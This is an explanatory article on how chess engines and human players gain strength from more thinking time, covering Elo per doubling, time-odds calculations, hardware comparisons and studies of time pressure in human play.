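An unbalanced opening starts the game close to the line between a draw and a win. Testers usually play each opening twice, with the two copies swapping sides. If one copy wins with the favoured side and draws with the other side, it scores 1½ points out of 2. From a balanced opening, the same small advantage in skill or time might produce two draws. But if an opening is so unbalanced that the favoured side always wins, each copy wins once, and the pair of games gives no more information than two draws.

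As thinking time grew, Stockfish 14's gain from each doubling fell by about three quarters in games from ordinary openings, but by only a third in games from unbalanced ones. The program and its thinking times were the same in both cases, so much of the decline with ordinary openings must have come from the openings, though not all of it.

The gain also depends on the opponent. Two copies of one program have the same evaluation, so they tend to misjudge the same positions and differ mainly in how deeply they search. A different program has other strengths and weaknesses, and factors that an extra ply doesn't affect may decide many of the games. The gain would then be larger in self-play than in matches against other programs.

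An old experiment with the chess machine Hitech fits this explanation. Hans Berliner and colleagues made a version called Lotech, with a much simpler evaluation, and had copies of both play one another at search depths of 4 to 9 plies. Robert Hyatt posted the results in a newsgroup thread started by Arsenault (1999), *Suggested chess experiment*. The Lotech copies that searched 7, 8 and 9 plies each scored 14 out of 16 against the Lotech copy that searched one ply less. That is a gain of about 340 Elo per ply, or roughly 1,000 over the three plies.

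Against Hitech, the same three plies added much less. The 6-ply Lotech scored 4 out of 16 against the 6-ply Hitech, and the 9-ply Lotech scored 9½, an improvement of about 260 Elo points. Against the 4-, 5- and 7-ply copies of Hitech, the improvement was between 370 and 490 points. Sixteen-game matches are too short to give an accurate ratio, but the difference is probably too large to be due to luck alone.

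If self-play exaggerated every gain by the same proportion, the curve would be too high but would still fall at the same rate. Nobody seems to have tested whether the exaggeration changes with thinking time. The exaggeration could matter a lot when someone combines self-play gains with gains from rating lists, where engines mostly play other engines.

In *WCCC 2016 Live games* (2016), Laskos fitted a single curve to gains of 148, 128 and 110 points from very fast games and 65 and 55 points from two public rating lists. He used it to predict a gain of less than 40 points per doubling at the speed of the top engine tournaments. A year later he predicted that once Komodo's rating reached 3700 to 3800, doubling its thinking time would gain it nothing and all its games against itself would be draws.

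In November 2020 another forum member pointed out that Stockfish 12 had already reached about 3700 on a blitz list and had lost only 13 of its 1,390 games. That seemed to support Laskos, but it prompted him to withdraw his general statements about the gain from doubling. In *Doubling of time control* he also withdrew his statements about the highest rating an engine could reach, although he still thought that returns diminish. One of his reasons was that the gain depends on how the rating formula treats draws, and the Fritz matches support this. The twelfth ply was worth 84 points when draws counted as half a win and 193 when they were left out.

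To show how ratings depend on the pool of opponents, he imagined a perfect player, a complete table of every chess position that gives the result with best play. It would never lose, but if chess is a draw, most of its moves would only keep the draw, and the table wouldn't favor the ones that set a weaker opponent difficult problems. It might draw many games that an imperfect but trickier engine would win, and so get a lower rating. An engine good enough at tricking its opponents could, in principle, keep raising its rating without limit in a pool of imperfect players. So curves of strength against thinking time don't all have to level off at the same Elo, even though each chess position has a best possible result.

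### A form of chess with few draws

If draws alone caused the decline, it should disappear in a version of chess where draws are rare, such as Fog of War chess. Each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so much of the opponent's position is usually hidden. A player wins by capturing the king, and there is no check or checkmate. Stalemate, normally a draw, is a win for the player who forces it. Games can still end in a draw by repetition or after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, but few do.

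*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first program to play this game better than any human. Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. Zhang and Sandholm also had Obscuro play against itself with eight successive doublings of thinking time, running 10,000 games for each doubling.

| Seconds per move | Score with more time | Draws | Gain in Elo |
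|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 56.4% | 9% | 45 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 56.5% | 12% | 45 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 56.7% | 15% | 47 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 54.0% | 16% | 28 |
| 1 to 2 | 53.7% | 16% | 26 |
| 2 to 4 | 52.3% | 15% | 16 |
| 4 to 8 | 52.4% | 15% | 17 |
| 8 to 16 | 52.3% | 16% | 16 |

The margin of error on each gain is six or seven points, so the fall from about 45 points to about 16 is real. Draws can't explain it. With 16% of games drawn, the copy with more time could have scored as much as 92%, far above its actual score. When draws are left out, the gain still falls from 49 points for the first doubling to 19 for the last. The share of draws hardly changed after the third doubling, while the gain fell by almost two thirds.

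Those reasons are less clear. Obscuro may have been getting close to the best possible play, with little left to gain. It may also have been making mistakes that more time doesn't correct. At each turn, up to about a million positions can be consistent with what Obscuro has seen, and it bases its search on a random sample of at most a few hundred. Extra time goes into searching further from that sample. Obscuro also judges positions with Stockfish 14's evaluation, which assumes that both players can see the whole board.

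In another test, Zhang and Sandholm replaced the Stockfish evaluation in Obscuro with a very simple one that considered only the pieces and the number of squares each player could see. The normal Obscuro scored 81.9% against this version, a gap of about 260 Elo, while all eight doublings together added about 240. A better evaluation might therefore make Obscuro considerably stronger even if more time no longer did, but nobody has tested one designed for hidden pieces.

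A flat curve is not enough to show that a player has nearly mastered a game, because extra time can be useless even to a player who is far from perfect. Blass gave an extreme example, a 20-move game in which the winner depends on whether a certain enormous number is odd or even. Working out that number takes 24 hours, so players with two hours would do no better than players with one, although both would be playing almost blindly.

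Hidden information also adds luck to the results. A player may choose the best move given what they can see and still lose a piece to an attacker they couldn't see. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to one who moved at random. This luck pulls scores towards 50%, and may be one reason why Obscuro's gains were so much smaller than those of ordinary chess engines at similar speeds. It would explain the decline only if luck decided more games as both sides thought for longer, which is possible because mistakes decide fewer games when both sides play better.

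Obscuro's results also don't show how much of the decline in ordinary chess comes from draws. The Fritz and Stockfish 14 matches are better evidence, and in both, draws seem to account for a large part of the decline. It is also unclear whether Obscuro's gains would have kept falling. The last three are almost equal, but a continued decline of 14% per doubling, like Komodo 9.3's, would have lowered the gain by only about four points over those three matches, which is less than the margin of error.

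## How much extra time a weaker engine needs to match a stronger one

A tester can express a difference in skill between two engines as a difference in speed by giving the weaker engine more time until each scores 50% against the other. Stockfish's developers call the ratio of the weaker engine's time to the stronger engine's time the equivalent time odds. If Stockfish 14 needs an hour to match Stockfish 17 with ten minutes, the equivalent time odds are 6.

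### From Elo points to a time factor

Call the Elo gap at equal time D, and suppose that every doubling of the weaker engine's time brings it g points closer. It then needs D/g doublings, so

equivalent time odds = 2^(D/g)

For a gap of 200 points, the answer depends heavily on g.

| Gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Equivalent time odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 8 | 256 |

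A modest error in g, the Elo gained per doubling of thinking time, can become a large error in the time needed, because halving g squares the time multiplier. By the old rule of 70 points per doubling, the weaker engine would need about 7 times as long to make up 200 points. If it gains only 50 points per doubling, it needs 16 times as long.

The gap and the gain also have to come from comparable games. Self-play may exaggerate g, which would make the extra time needed look too small. It is safer to have the two engines play each other and raise the weaker one's time until it scores 50%. A 50% score means a gap of zero under any rating formula, so the result doesn't depend on how the formula treats draws.

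### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

The Stockfish project did this with versions 17 and 14, in the same matches that showed how much version 14 gains per doubling. The table gives version 17's Elo lead at each of its two time controls, based on the raw results in *Useful data*.

| Version 14's time | 10+0.1, unbalanced openings | 10+0.1, balanced openings | 60+0.6, unbalanced openings | 60+0.6, balanced openings |
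|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as version 17 | 165 | 108 | 164 | 72 |
| 4 times | 42 | 11 | 88 | 19 |
| 6 times | 7 | −5 | 63 | 12 |
| 8 times | −18 | −15 | 46 | 7 |

At 10+0.1, version 14 needs between 6 and 8 times as much time to match the stronger engine from unbalanced openings, and between 4 and 6 times as much from balanced ones. Interpolation gives factors of 6.5 and 5.3, respectively, and the project's estimate is about 6.

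At 60+0.6, the project estimates that version 14 needs 16 times as long to match version 17. It tested version 14 with at most 8 times as long, and version 17 still led by 7 Elo from balanced openings. That lead is small but isn't luck, since version 17 won 2,169 of the pairs of games from the same opening and lost 722. The other 92% of pairs were level.

The figure of 16 is therefore an extrapolation. If the next doubling adds as many Elo points as the step from 4 to 8 times did, version 14 will catch up at about 17 times the time from unbalanced openings and 12 times from balanced ones. The project also uses another scale, normalized game pair Elo, which depends much less on the openings:

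100 × log10(pairs won / pairs lost)

On this scale, a 2–0 result in a pair of games counts double and tied pairs don't count. With equal time at 60+0.6, version 17's lead is 221 from unbalanced openings and 205 from balanced ones, compared with 164 and 72 in ordinary Elo. Extending these results in the same way gives factors of 16 and 15. So 16 is a reasonable estimate, but nobody has published a match that tests it, with version 14 at 960+9.6 against version 17 at 60+0.6.

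### Why the Elo gap can shrink while the time factor grows

With balanced openings, the slower games reduced version 17's lead from 108 points to 72 but roughly tripled the time version 14 needs to catch up. The time factor depends on D/g, and g, the gain per doubling, fell by 60% while D fell by a third. At 10+0.1, about 2.4 doublings made up 108 points, an average of 45 each. At 60+0.6, about four doublings have to make up 72 points, an average of 18 each.

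With equal time and balanced openings, version 17 won 31 game pairs for each one it lost at 10+0.1, and 103 for each one it lost at 60+0.6. Version 14 was therefore even further from winning as many pairs as it lost at the slower time control. But the share of level pairs also rose, from 45% to 62%, which pulled the overall score towards 50% and reduced the Elo gap. In the thread where Kominek discussed the blitz and rapid rating lists, Peter Berger reported that Crafty nearly always gets at least one draw in about ten slow games against the newest engines. One draw and nine losses corresponds to a gap of only about 510 Elo, however much time Crafty would need to play as well as its opponent.

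Kominek found the same narrowing across many versions of Stockfish. He fixed the number of nodes per move and measured each version's lead over Stockfish 10. The games started from the 324 positions of Chess 324, which keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles the other pieces behind the pawns. For Stockfish 12 and later, the lead was largest between 16,000 and 260,000 nodes per move, which takes one processor core a fraction of a second. Kominek suggests that engines searching fewer nodes are too weak to exploit each other's mistakes, while those searching more make fewer mistakes. He estimates that engines on top tournament hardware search about 2 billion nodes per move in blitz and over 100 billion in classical games, far above the range where the versions differ most.

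In the ratings that the Computer Chess Index (2026) published in March, Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 11 also shrank at longer time controls. It was 395 points at the shortest of the three, 244 at the middle one and 225 at the longest.

An older experiment by Kominek, from January 2023, shows that self-play gains can be badly misleading. Different versions of Stockfish played one another at up to 260,000 nodes per move. Beyond that, each version played only copies of itself with more or fewer nodes. When Kominek put the results on a single rating scale, Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 10 would lose heavily to Stockfish 15.1 at half a billion nodes per move, even though these ratings put it far ahead.

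He later tested versions 10 and 11 against each other. Stockfish 10 had the higher rating on that scale, but Stockfish 11 came out 39 Elo ahead when each had half a billion nodes, with 123 wins, 50 losses and 475 draws. Stockfish 11 gained 45 Elo from the last doubling before that level. If Stockfish 10 gains about as much, it would need a little less than twice the time to catch up.

The newer versions were better players, but there was a low limit on the Elo they could gain from extra search, which Kominek attributes to draws. Starting with Stockfish 12, the engine could always draw a certain share of the 324 positions, even against a copy with many more nodes.

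### When no amount of time is enough

The formula 2^(D/g) always gives an answer, because it assumes that the gains never run out. Suppose instead that the first doubling gains g points and each later one gains r times as much as the one before, where r is less than 1. After n doublings the total is

g + gr + gr² + … + gr^(n−1) = g(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If the next doubling of thinking time gains g Elo points and each later doubling gains r times as much as the one before, with r between 0 and 1, the total gain after n doublings is g(1 − r^n)/(1 − r). This approaches g/(1 − r) as n grows. If the first gain is 50 points and each later gain is 15% smaller than the one before, r is 0.85 and the total can never exceed 50/0.15, or about 333 points.

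| Elo gap | Time factor if every doubling gains 50 | Time factor if gains start at 50 and shrink by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 16 | 50 |
| 300 | 64 | 18,000 |
| 350 | 128 | None |

The shrinking gain per doubling hardly matters for small gaps. As the gap approaches 333 points, the multiple of thinking time needed rises towards infinity, and no amount of extra time can close a larger gap. If the next doubling is worth only 25 points, the limit falls to 167 points. A gap of 200 points would need 256 times the thinking time if every doubling were worth 25 points, but with shrinking gains it can't be closed.

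Taken literally, this can't be true of chess, because the game is finite. An engine with unlimited time and memory could examine every possible line and play perfectly. No opponent could then score more than 50% against it if each side played White equally often. But no real computer could search that many positions, so a curve that levels off might still describe the results for any amount of thinking time a tester could allow.

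### Two ways to continue Komodo's curve

Komodo 9.3's eighth and last doubling was worth 51 Elo points. If each further gain is 15% smaller than the one before, the points still to come are

51 × 0.85 / (1 − 0.85) = 289

A forum member called Ajedrecista got a much lower figure in *Doubling of time control* in October 2016. Ajedrecista converted Komodo's total gain after each doubling into an expected score against the original 10+0.1 copy, so that the 144 points from the first doubling became 70% and the total of 766 became 98.8%. The next step was to fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards a ceiling:

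score after n doublings = 0.9931 × exp(−0.665 × exp(−0.641n))

As n grows, the inner exponential shrinks towards zero and the score approaches 99.31%. That score corresponds to 863 Elo, only 97 more than Komodo had already gained.

The two continuations are fairly close at first. The next doubling gains 43 points at a 15% decline and 33 on the Gompertz curve. After four doublings, the total gains are 138 and 71. If a rival were 150 points stronger than Komodo at the longest time control in the series, Komodo would need about 23 times as long to catch up at a 15% decline, and would never catch up on the Gompertz curve.

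Neither limit is well supported. Ajedrecista first set the ceiling at a score of 100%, which puts no limit on Elo, but that curve overshot Komodo's measured total by 195 points. The 99.31% ceiling is the average of eight estimates, one for each doubling. With a ceiling of 99.5%, Komodo would have about 154 points left to gain instead of 97. The constant rate of decline is also only an approximation, because Komodo's gains shrank faster towards the end. The decline averaged 18% over the last three steps. At that rate, Komodo would have 232 points left to gain.

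Extrapolating a doubling or two beyond the data is therefore much safer than estimating where the gains end. Longer matches would help to choose between the curves, but they soon need a lot of computing time. At two doublings beyond the end of the series, 3,000 games of 60 moves would take one processor core more than two years.

### Old engines and new machines

Two engines can also be made equal by slowing the stronger one down, and this can give a very different factor. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed trying both in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted to know how fast software improves, as evidence about how quickly AI might improve once it does much of the research itself. Programmers tune an engine for the computers of its time, so he suggested two experiments:

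- Run a new engine on an old machine, and find how little computing power it needs to match the old engine.
- Run the old engine on a new machine, and find how much computing power it needs to match the new engine.

For example, he imagined that the new engine might need only 1% of the old machine's power, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the power of the new one.

A LessWrong user called hippke had already done something close to the first experiment. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Garry Kasparov's level, about 2850 Elo, on a 486 home computer from 1994, three years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. To make the estimate, hippke limited how many nodes Stockfish searched on a modern machine, then worked out which old processors could have searched that many.

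For a rerun in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke started with Stockfish 8 rated 3302 at 17.5 million nodes per move, then halved the nodes twelve times, subtracting the Elo lost at each step. On the resulting curve, Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 at roughly 83,000 nodes per move, about a two-hundredth of the starting number. The rerun moved the date when Stockfish 8 could have played at that level on a home computer to 1997. The engines people actually ran on home computers didn't reach it until about 2006.

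The first four halvings, including the doubtful 14-point result, lowered the rating by only 97 points in total. If the true losses are larger, Stockfish 8 needs more nodes to reach 2850. But according to the post, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search 6,200 nodes per second. Even if Stockfish needed ten times as many nodes, that computer could search them in a little over two minutes, about the average time per move in a classical game. The rating comparison is less reliable, because 3302 comes from an engine list and 2850 from FIDE's list of human players.

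*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. In fast games, the older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one. Over those eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster. An eightfold increase in computing power gained Stockfish 3 about 189 Elo points, half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list.

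Older software needed much more extra time. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, was roughly level with Stockfish 13 when Rebel searched 16 million nodes per move and Stockfish searched 20,000. This is equivalent to time odds of about 800 to 1, but only when Stockfish moved in a fortieth of a second. When both engines had about 2 seconds per move, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, a deficit of 941 ± 63 Elo.

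By hippke's estimate, Rebel gained 274 points from searching about 200 times as many nodes as it could on a 1994 computer, or 36 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining the 941 more points it needs to catch up would take 26 more doublings, or about 70 million times as much computing power. The estimate combines ratings from two unconnected lists, so 36 may be too low. But even at 70 points per doubling, the factor would be about 11,000, far above 800.

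The factor is much smaller when Stockfish has very little time, because Stockfish is then on the steep part of its curve and loses a lot of Elo each time its thinking time is halved. Speeding up Rebel instead relies on the flatter part of Rebel's curve, where each doubling adds less Elo. For the same reason, hippke concluded that the share of chess progress that comes from faster computers is not fixed. It was about half for the eight years between the two versions of Stockfish, and about 23% for the quarter of a century since Rebel.

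### A small network with ten times the search

The comparisons so far involve programs that differ in both how they search and how they evaluate positions. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) used the same kind of search with a large and a small neural network. Each network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning to guide the search. The large network learned chess by playing against itself. Braun then trained the small one on 20 million positions saved from those games, a form of distillation (transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one). The Elo ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed numbers of nodes.

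| Network | Parameters | 10,000 searches per move | 100,000 searches per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6.32 million | 3,114 | 3,251 | 137 |
| Small | 0.47 million | 2,697 | 2,873 | 176 |

With 10,000 searches each, the small network was rated 417 Elo points below the large one. Increasing the small network's searches to 100,000 raised its rating by 176 points, less than half the gap, and left it 241 points below the large network with 10,000. Each match had only 100 games, and the ratings have margins of error of 50 to 60 points, but the remaining gap is much larger than that.

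The small network gained about 53 Elo points per doubling. If that rate held, it would need about 230 times as many searches to match the large network. If its gains instead shrank by 15% with each doubling, all the doublings after 10,000 searches would add about 420 points in total, barely enough to close the gap.

Comparing networks at equal numbers of searches puts a small network at a slight disadvantage, because each of its searches takes less time. Braun tested this with another small network, about a thirteenth the size of the one it learned from. With 64 searches each, the small network trailed by 291 points, and it needed 850 searches to draw level. It required about a thirteenth of the arithmetic per position, so its 850 searches took no more arithmetic than 64 of the large network's. On real hardware, though, it completed only 186 searches in the time the large network took for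 64, and it still trailed by 166 points.

A third, somewhat larger student network trailed by 176 points when each side ran 25 searches and by 258 when each ran 250. Braun attributes the wider gap to deeper search, which amplified the better network's advantage instead of making up for the weaker one's errors.

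## How much worse people play with less time

The evidence about people is less direct than the evidence about engines, because researchers can't match a grandmaster against a copy of the same grandmaster with half the time. Blitz ratings don't show how much worse people play with less time, since everyone on the blitz list is short of time. To measure the loss, researchers need a standard that stays the same when the players speed up. They have used both an engine that judges the moves and an opponent who still has the full amount of time.

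### Judging the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master who investigates cheating in chess, estimates a player's Elo from the quality of the moves alone. The result is an intrinsic performance rating. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, outlines the method. An engine gives a value to every legal move in a position, and a statistical model turns the values into the probability that a player of a given skill would choose each move. In its simplest form, a move that is worse than the best one by an amount δ has the probability

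p(δ) = p₁^exp(βδ)

where p₁ is the probability of the best move and β is larger for players who notice smaller differences. Suppose the best move has a probability of 50%. A slightly worse move for which exp(βδ) is 2 then has a probability of 0.5², or 25%, and a bad move for which it is 4 has about 6%. The full model has separate parameters for noticing small differences and for avoiding large mistakes.

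Regan adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions match how often the player chose the engine's move and how much value the player lost by choosing other moves. He then converts the parameters to Elo using classical games from 2010 to 2019 between players with nearly equal ratings. An intrinsic rating of 2400 at a blitz tournament therefore means the moves were about as good as those of 2400-rated players in classical games.

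In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), Regan gives preliminary results for elite rapid events. Players' intrinsic ratings fell by 200 to 210 points in the Melody Amber tournaments, which used 25+10, and by 280 to 290 in the World Rapid Championships, which used 15+10. The 2025 slides give drops he measured in 2015 of 240 points at 15+10 and 575 at 3+2 blitz, each with an error margin of about 25. The table converts these drops into points per halving of thinking time, starting from a classical game with 150 minutes for 60 moves.

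| Time control | Minutes for 60 moves | Halvings from 150 minutes | Drop in Elo | Drop per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25+10 | 35 | 2.1 | 200–210 | 95–100 |
| 15+10, 2018 figure | 25 | 2.6 | 280–290 | 108–112 |
| 15+10, 2015 figure | 25 | 2.6 | 240 | 93 |
| 3+2 | 5 | 4.9 | 575 | 117 |

Halving the thinking time lowers performance by roughly 100 Elo points. By these figures, a grandmaster rated 2700 plays blitz about as well as a 2125 player plays classical chess. The figures in the last column would be somewhat lower if measured from a longer classical game. Some elite events allow 210 minutes for 60 moves, and the drop from that baseline is about 79 points per halving at 25+10 and about 107 at 3+2.

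Whether players lose more points with each halving of time than with the one before depends on which 15+10 figure is right. With the 2015 figure, they lose 93 points per halving between 150 minutes and 25, and 144 per halving between 25 and 5. Each doubling would then add about 16% less than the previous one, close to the 13 or 14% decline in the best engine measurements. With the 2018 figure, the losses are about 110 and 125 points per halving, and the decline is only 5% per doubling.

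Regan warns that his intrinsic ratings may give too much credit for accuracy and too little for setting the opponent difficult problems. If rushed opponents set easier problems, good moves are easier to find in blitz, and the real loss of strength is larger than the measured one. The conversion from move quality to Elo is also less reliable for amateurs. Regan told Krunic (2024), in *Will it become fair enough?*, that move quality and rating have a linear relationship above about 2000, but that FIDE's ratings below that level had become too spread out. The same decline in move quality would then look like a larger Elo loss for an amateur than for a grandmaster.

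Magnus Carlsen seems to be an exception. He won the tiebreak of the 2018 World Championship 3–0 at 25+10, and Regan put his intrinsic rating in those games at 2945 ± 190. Carlsen's classical rating was about 2835, so a typical drop would have left him near 2630. His opponent, Fabiano Caruana, showed the usual drop, to 2575. Carlsen also showed no drop in his 2016 tiebreak, with an intrinsic rating of 2835 ± 250.

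These samples are very small. Caruana's figure is based on fewer than 100 moves, and Regan looked at the games because Carlsen had just won. Regan also agreed with a reader that a winner's figures are often too high when the loser puts up little resistance, although he thought Caruana had played reasonably well for rapid chess. Carlsen's play may well decline less than other grandmasters' in faster games, but two tiebreaks are too few to measure the difference.

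### The same grandmasters at two speeds

In 1998 and 1999, the organisers of the classical tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands added a blitz tournament. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) used this to compare 20 grandmasters, with an average rating of 2671, at both speeds. The study kept 104 pairs of games in which the same two players met once with about 3 minutes per move and once with about 7.5 seconds, which means their thinking time was halved about four and a half times.

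The engine Fritz 9 found a better move than the one played in 20% of positions in the slow games and 27% in the blitz games. The average loss from an inferior move rose from 0.98 pawns to 1.45. Together, these changes almost doubled the average loss per move, from 0.20 pawns to 0.38. Of the 20 players, 18 did worse at blitz. The average grandmaster played blitz about as inaccurately as the losers of the slow games, who lost 0.39 pawns per move.

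Pawns per move don't convert neatly into Elo. Once one side is winning easily, a mistake of several pawns can leave the result unchanged but still count fully in these averages. The study still shows that elite players get substantially worse with less time, which agrees with earlier work by Chabris and Hearst. According to Vidulich and Tsang, that work found that grandmasters rated 2530 to 2790 made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in classical ones.

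The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon had reached a different conclusion in 1996. They studied Garry Kasparov's exhibitions against several masters or grandmasters at once, in which he had much less time per game than his opponents. His performance rating was 2646, compared with 2750 in ordinary play. Gobet and Simon considered this a slight drop and took it as evidence that experts find their moves mainly by recognising familiar patterns, which takes little time.

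A drop of about 100 points is considerable at that level. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) point out in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* that it would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth at the time of the exhibitions, and to about 60th when they were writing.

The loss is small compared with Regan's figures, though. Against six opponents, Kasparov would have had about a sixth of the usual time for each game, or 2.6 halvings, which makes the loss about 40 points per halving. But in these exhibitions, unlike in ordinary fast games, he could think about one game while standing at another board, and his opponents had to choose their moves without knowing exactly when he would return. The rating also came from the results of one player's games, so it is a less reliable guide to how much strength players lose per halving than intrinsic ratings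 from many players.

### Players who give up half their clock

A feature of Lichess, a free chess website, comes close to the missing experiment. In its tournaments, a player can "berserk", which means giving up half of their clock before the game begins for an extra tournament point if they win, while the opponent keeps the full time. *Fair time handicaps*, a post on the site, analyses tens of thousands of games between players rated 1500 to 2300 in which only the higher-rated player berserked. It compares the results with the Elo formula's predictions to estimate how many Elo points weaker the berserkers played.

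| Time control | Berserker's time | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5+0 | 2 min 30 s | 155 |
| 3+0 | 1 min 30 s | 168 |
| 1+0 | 30 s | 293 |

Halving the time hurts performance more here than in Regan's data, as expected if the effect grows as the time shrinks. But the players chose when to berserk. Those who are good at very fast chess, or who expect to win anyway, have more reason to do it, so the average player's performance might drop more than these figures suggest. Other players may berserk to fit in more games, and play carelessly, which would make halving the clock look more harmful than it is.

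The calculation also has no comparison group. If favourites score less than the Elo formula predicts even with a full clock, that shortfall is counted as an effect of berserking. In amateur FIDE games, according to Regan, underdogs rated 260 points below their opponents should have scored under 20% but scored over 30%. A favourite who scores 70% is performing as if the gap were 147 points, which is 113 points less than the actual gap, even though neither player gave up time. The problem is probably smaller on Lichess, which updates its ratings after every game, but the post doesn't rule it out.

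Players also use part of their clock time to move the pieces. Suppose a player spends 15 seconds of each game handling the mouse. Halving a one-minute clock then cuts the thinking time from 45 seconds to 15, a factor of three. The 293 points would correspond to 185 per halving of thinking time, while the figures for 3+0 and 5+0 would fall only slightly, to about 148 and 144. For games at a real board, the post allows 30 seconds for moving the pieces.

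At these speeds, many games also end because a player runs out of time. *Should you get into time trouble more often?*, another Lichess post, estimates that this happens in about 20% of five-minute games, 25% of three-minute games and over half of bullet games, which give each player a minute or two. A berserker who runs out of time in a winning position loses Elo without choosing worse moves. Engines in self-play matches rarely lose this way, so the 293 points are not comparable with an engine's gain per doubling.

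*Fair time handicaps* used the results to set time odds for a small tournament. A player rated 2217 with the white pieces got 1 minute and 1 second, an opponent rated 1969 got 4 minutes, and both received 2 more seconds per move. The favourites scored 10½ points over 20 games, close to the intended 50%, but 20 games are too few to distinguish well-chosen odds from odds that were off by 100 Elo points.

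Increments complicate the idea of halving a player's time, because the way a player receives time can matter as much as the amount. In *Accuracy And Ratings On Chess.com*, Komodo's Larry Kaufman, posting as hissha, compared the website's accuracy scores for players with similar blitz ratings. Accuracy was higher at 5+0 than at 3+0 by the equivalent of about 150 points on the site's blitz scale. This is roughly 200 points per doubling of time, or 160 per doubling on the site's more compressed rapid scale. Accuracy rose by another 152 blitz points from 5+0 to 3+2, even though 3+2 gives less total time in games shorter than 60 moves. Kaufman attributes this to players without an increment having to save time in case the game is long.

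### Why long thinks go with bad moves

Moves that players made quickly got higher ratings than moves they thought about for longer. Comparing the two might seem a simpler way to measure the value of time, but it gives the opposite of the result one would expect. Regan calculated intrinsic ratings by thinking time for players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. Their moves made within 10 seconds were rated 3235, and those that took 5 to 10 minutes were rated 1460. For children under eight at a world championship, the ratings were 2860 for quick moves and 650 for slow ones.

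In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) studied more than 215,000 moves from professional games. In classical chess, players were about 2 percentage points less likely to play the engine's best move for each extra minute they spent on a move. This held when the researchers compared moves by the same player in the same game and adjusted for how much computation an engine needed for the position. The likely reason is that players think longer when they find a position difficult, and engine-based measures of difficulty capture only part of what makes a position hard for a person.

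Players also seem to know roughly when thinking will help. For *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues studied over 12 million Lichess games. For each position, they had Stockfish choose one move after searching a single ply and another after searching 15, then calculated how much the deeper choice improved the chance of winning. In ten-minute games, players thought about 6.7 seconds longer where the deeper choice improved that chance by 40 percentage points than where it made no difference. In one-minute games, they thought about 0.67 seconds longer, so the increase shrank in proportion to the time available. Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the benefit of deeper search, though the difference was modest.

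This helps explain why people can lose most of their time without their play collapsing. Someone with half as long can play the obvious moves even faster and save more of their time for positions where a mistake would be serious. Halving a player's total time therefore weakens their play less than halving their time on every move would.

The time left on the clock is a better guide to how time pressure affects play than the time spent on a move. Regan rated the play in the senior championship at 2175 overall, but at 1540 (±280) when players had three minutes or less left. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured move quality in about 329,000 positions from rapid, blitz and bullet games on Lichess. Players with over half of their starting time left gave away the equivalent of 0.60 pawns per move on average, and those with under 5% left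 gave away 1.36.

Some of that difference comes from the positions, because players tend to run short of time in long or complicated games. To separate the effect of time pressure from that of the position, Dziwniel and Lu trained a neural network to predict human moves from the board and the clock. They then gave it positions that players had faced in severe time trouble, and changed only the clock and recent move times. With the true times, it predicted blunders in 11.4% of the positions, close to the players' actual 11.6%. When the inputs were changed to indicate plenty of time, the prediction fell to 9.0%. By this estimate, extra time would have prevented about a fifth of the blunders, and the rest came from the positions or the players' limits. The estimate relies on the model's predictions, since the players weren't actually given more time.

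The last few seconds have the largest effect on results. *How the Evaluation and Clock impact Results of Blitz Games*, a 2026 post on the blog Chess Engine Lab, looks at how often players with the better position won three-minute games. Having two minutes left instead of three made little difference. The scores moved sharply towards 50% only when 10 to 30 seconds remained, and when players rated 2200 had less than five seconds, those with winning positions scored hardly more than those with losing ones. But both players had similar amounts of time in these games, so their play may have deteriorated well before the results changed.

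### Whether stronger players gain more

If experts choose most of their moves by recognising patterns, time pressure should hurt them less than it hurts weaker players. A 1988 experiment by Calderwood and colleagues gives this only weak support. As Vidulich and Tsang describe it, three masters played about as well at blitz as in slower games, while three weaker players got worse. But the quality ratings were a chess expert's opinion, and in the slower games they didn't distinguish the masters from the weaker players, even though the masters should have beaten them almost every time.

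Larger datasets show the opposite. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses games from a chess server that recorded the time remaining at every move, and finds that extra time reduced the blunder rate of higher-rated players by a larger proportion than that of lower-rated players. Van Harreveld and colleagues found that differences in skill predicted results less well at faster speeds, both online and in World Championship matches, as one would expect if less time hurts stronger players more.

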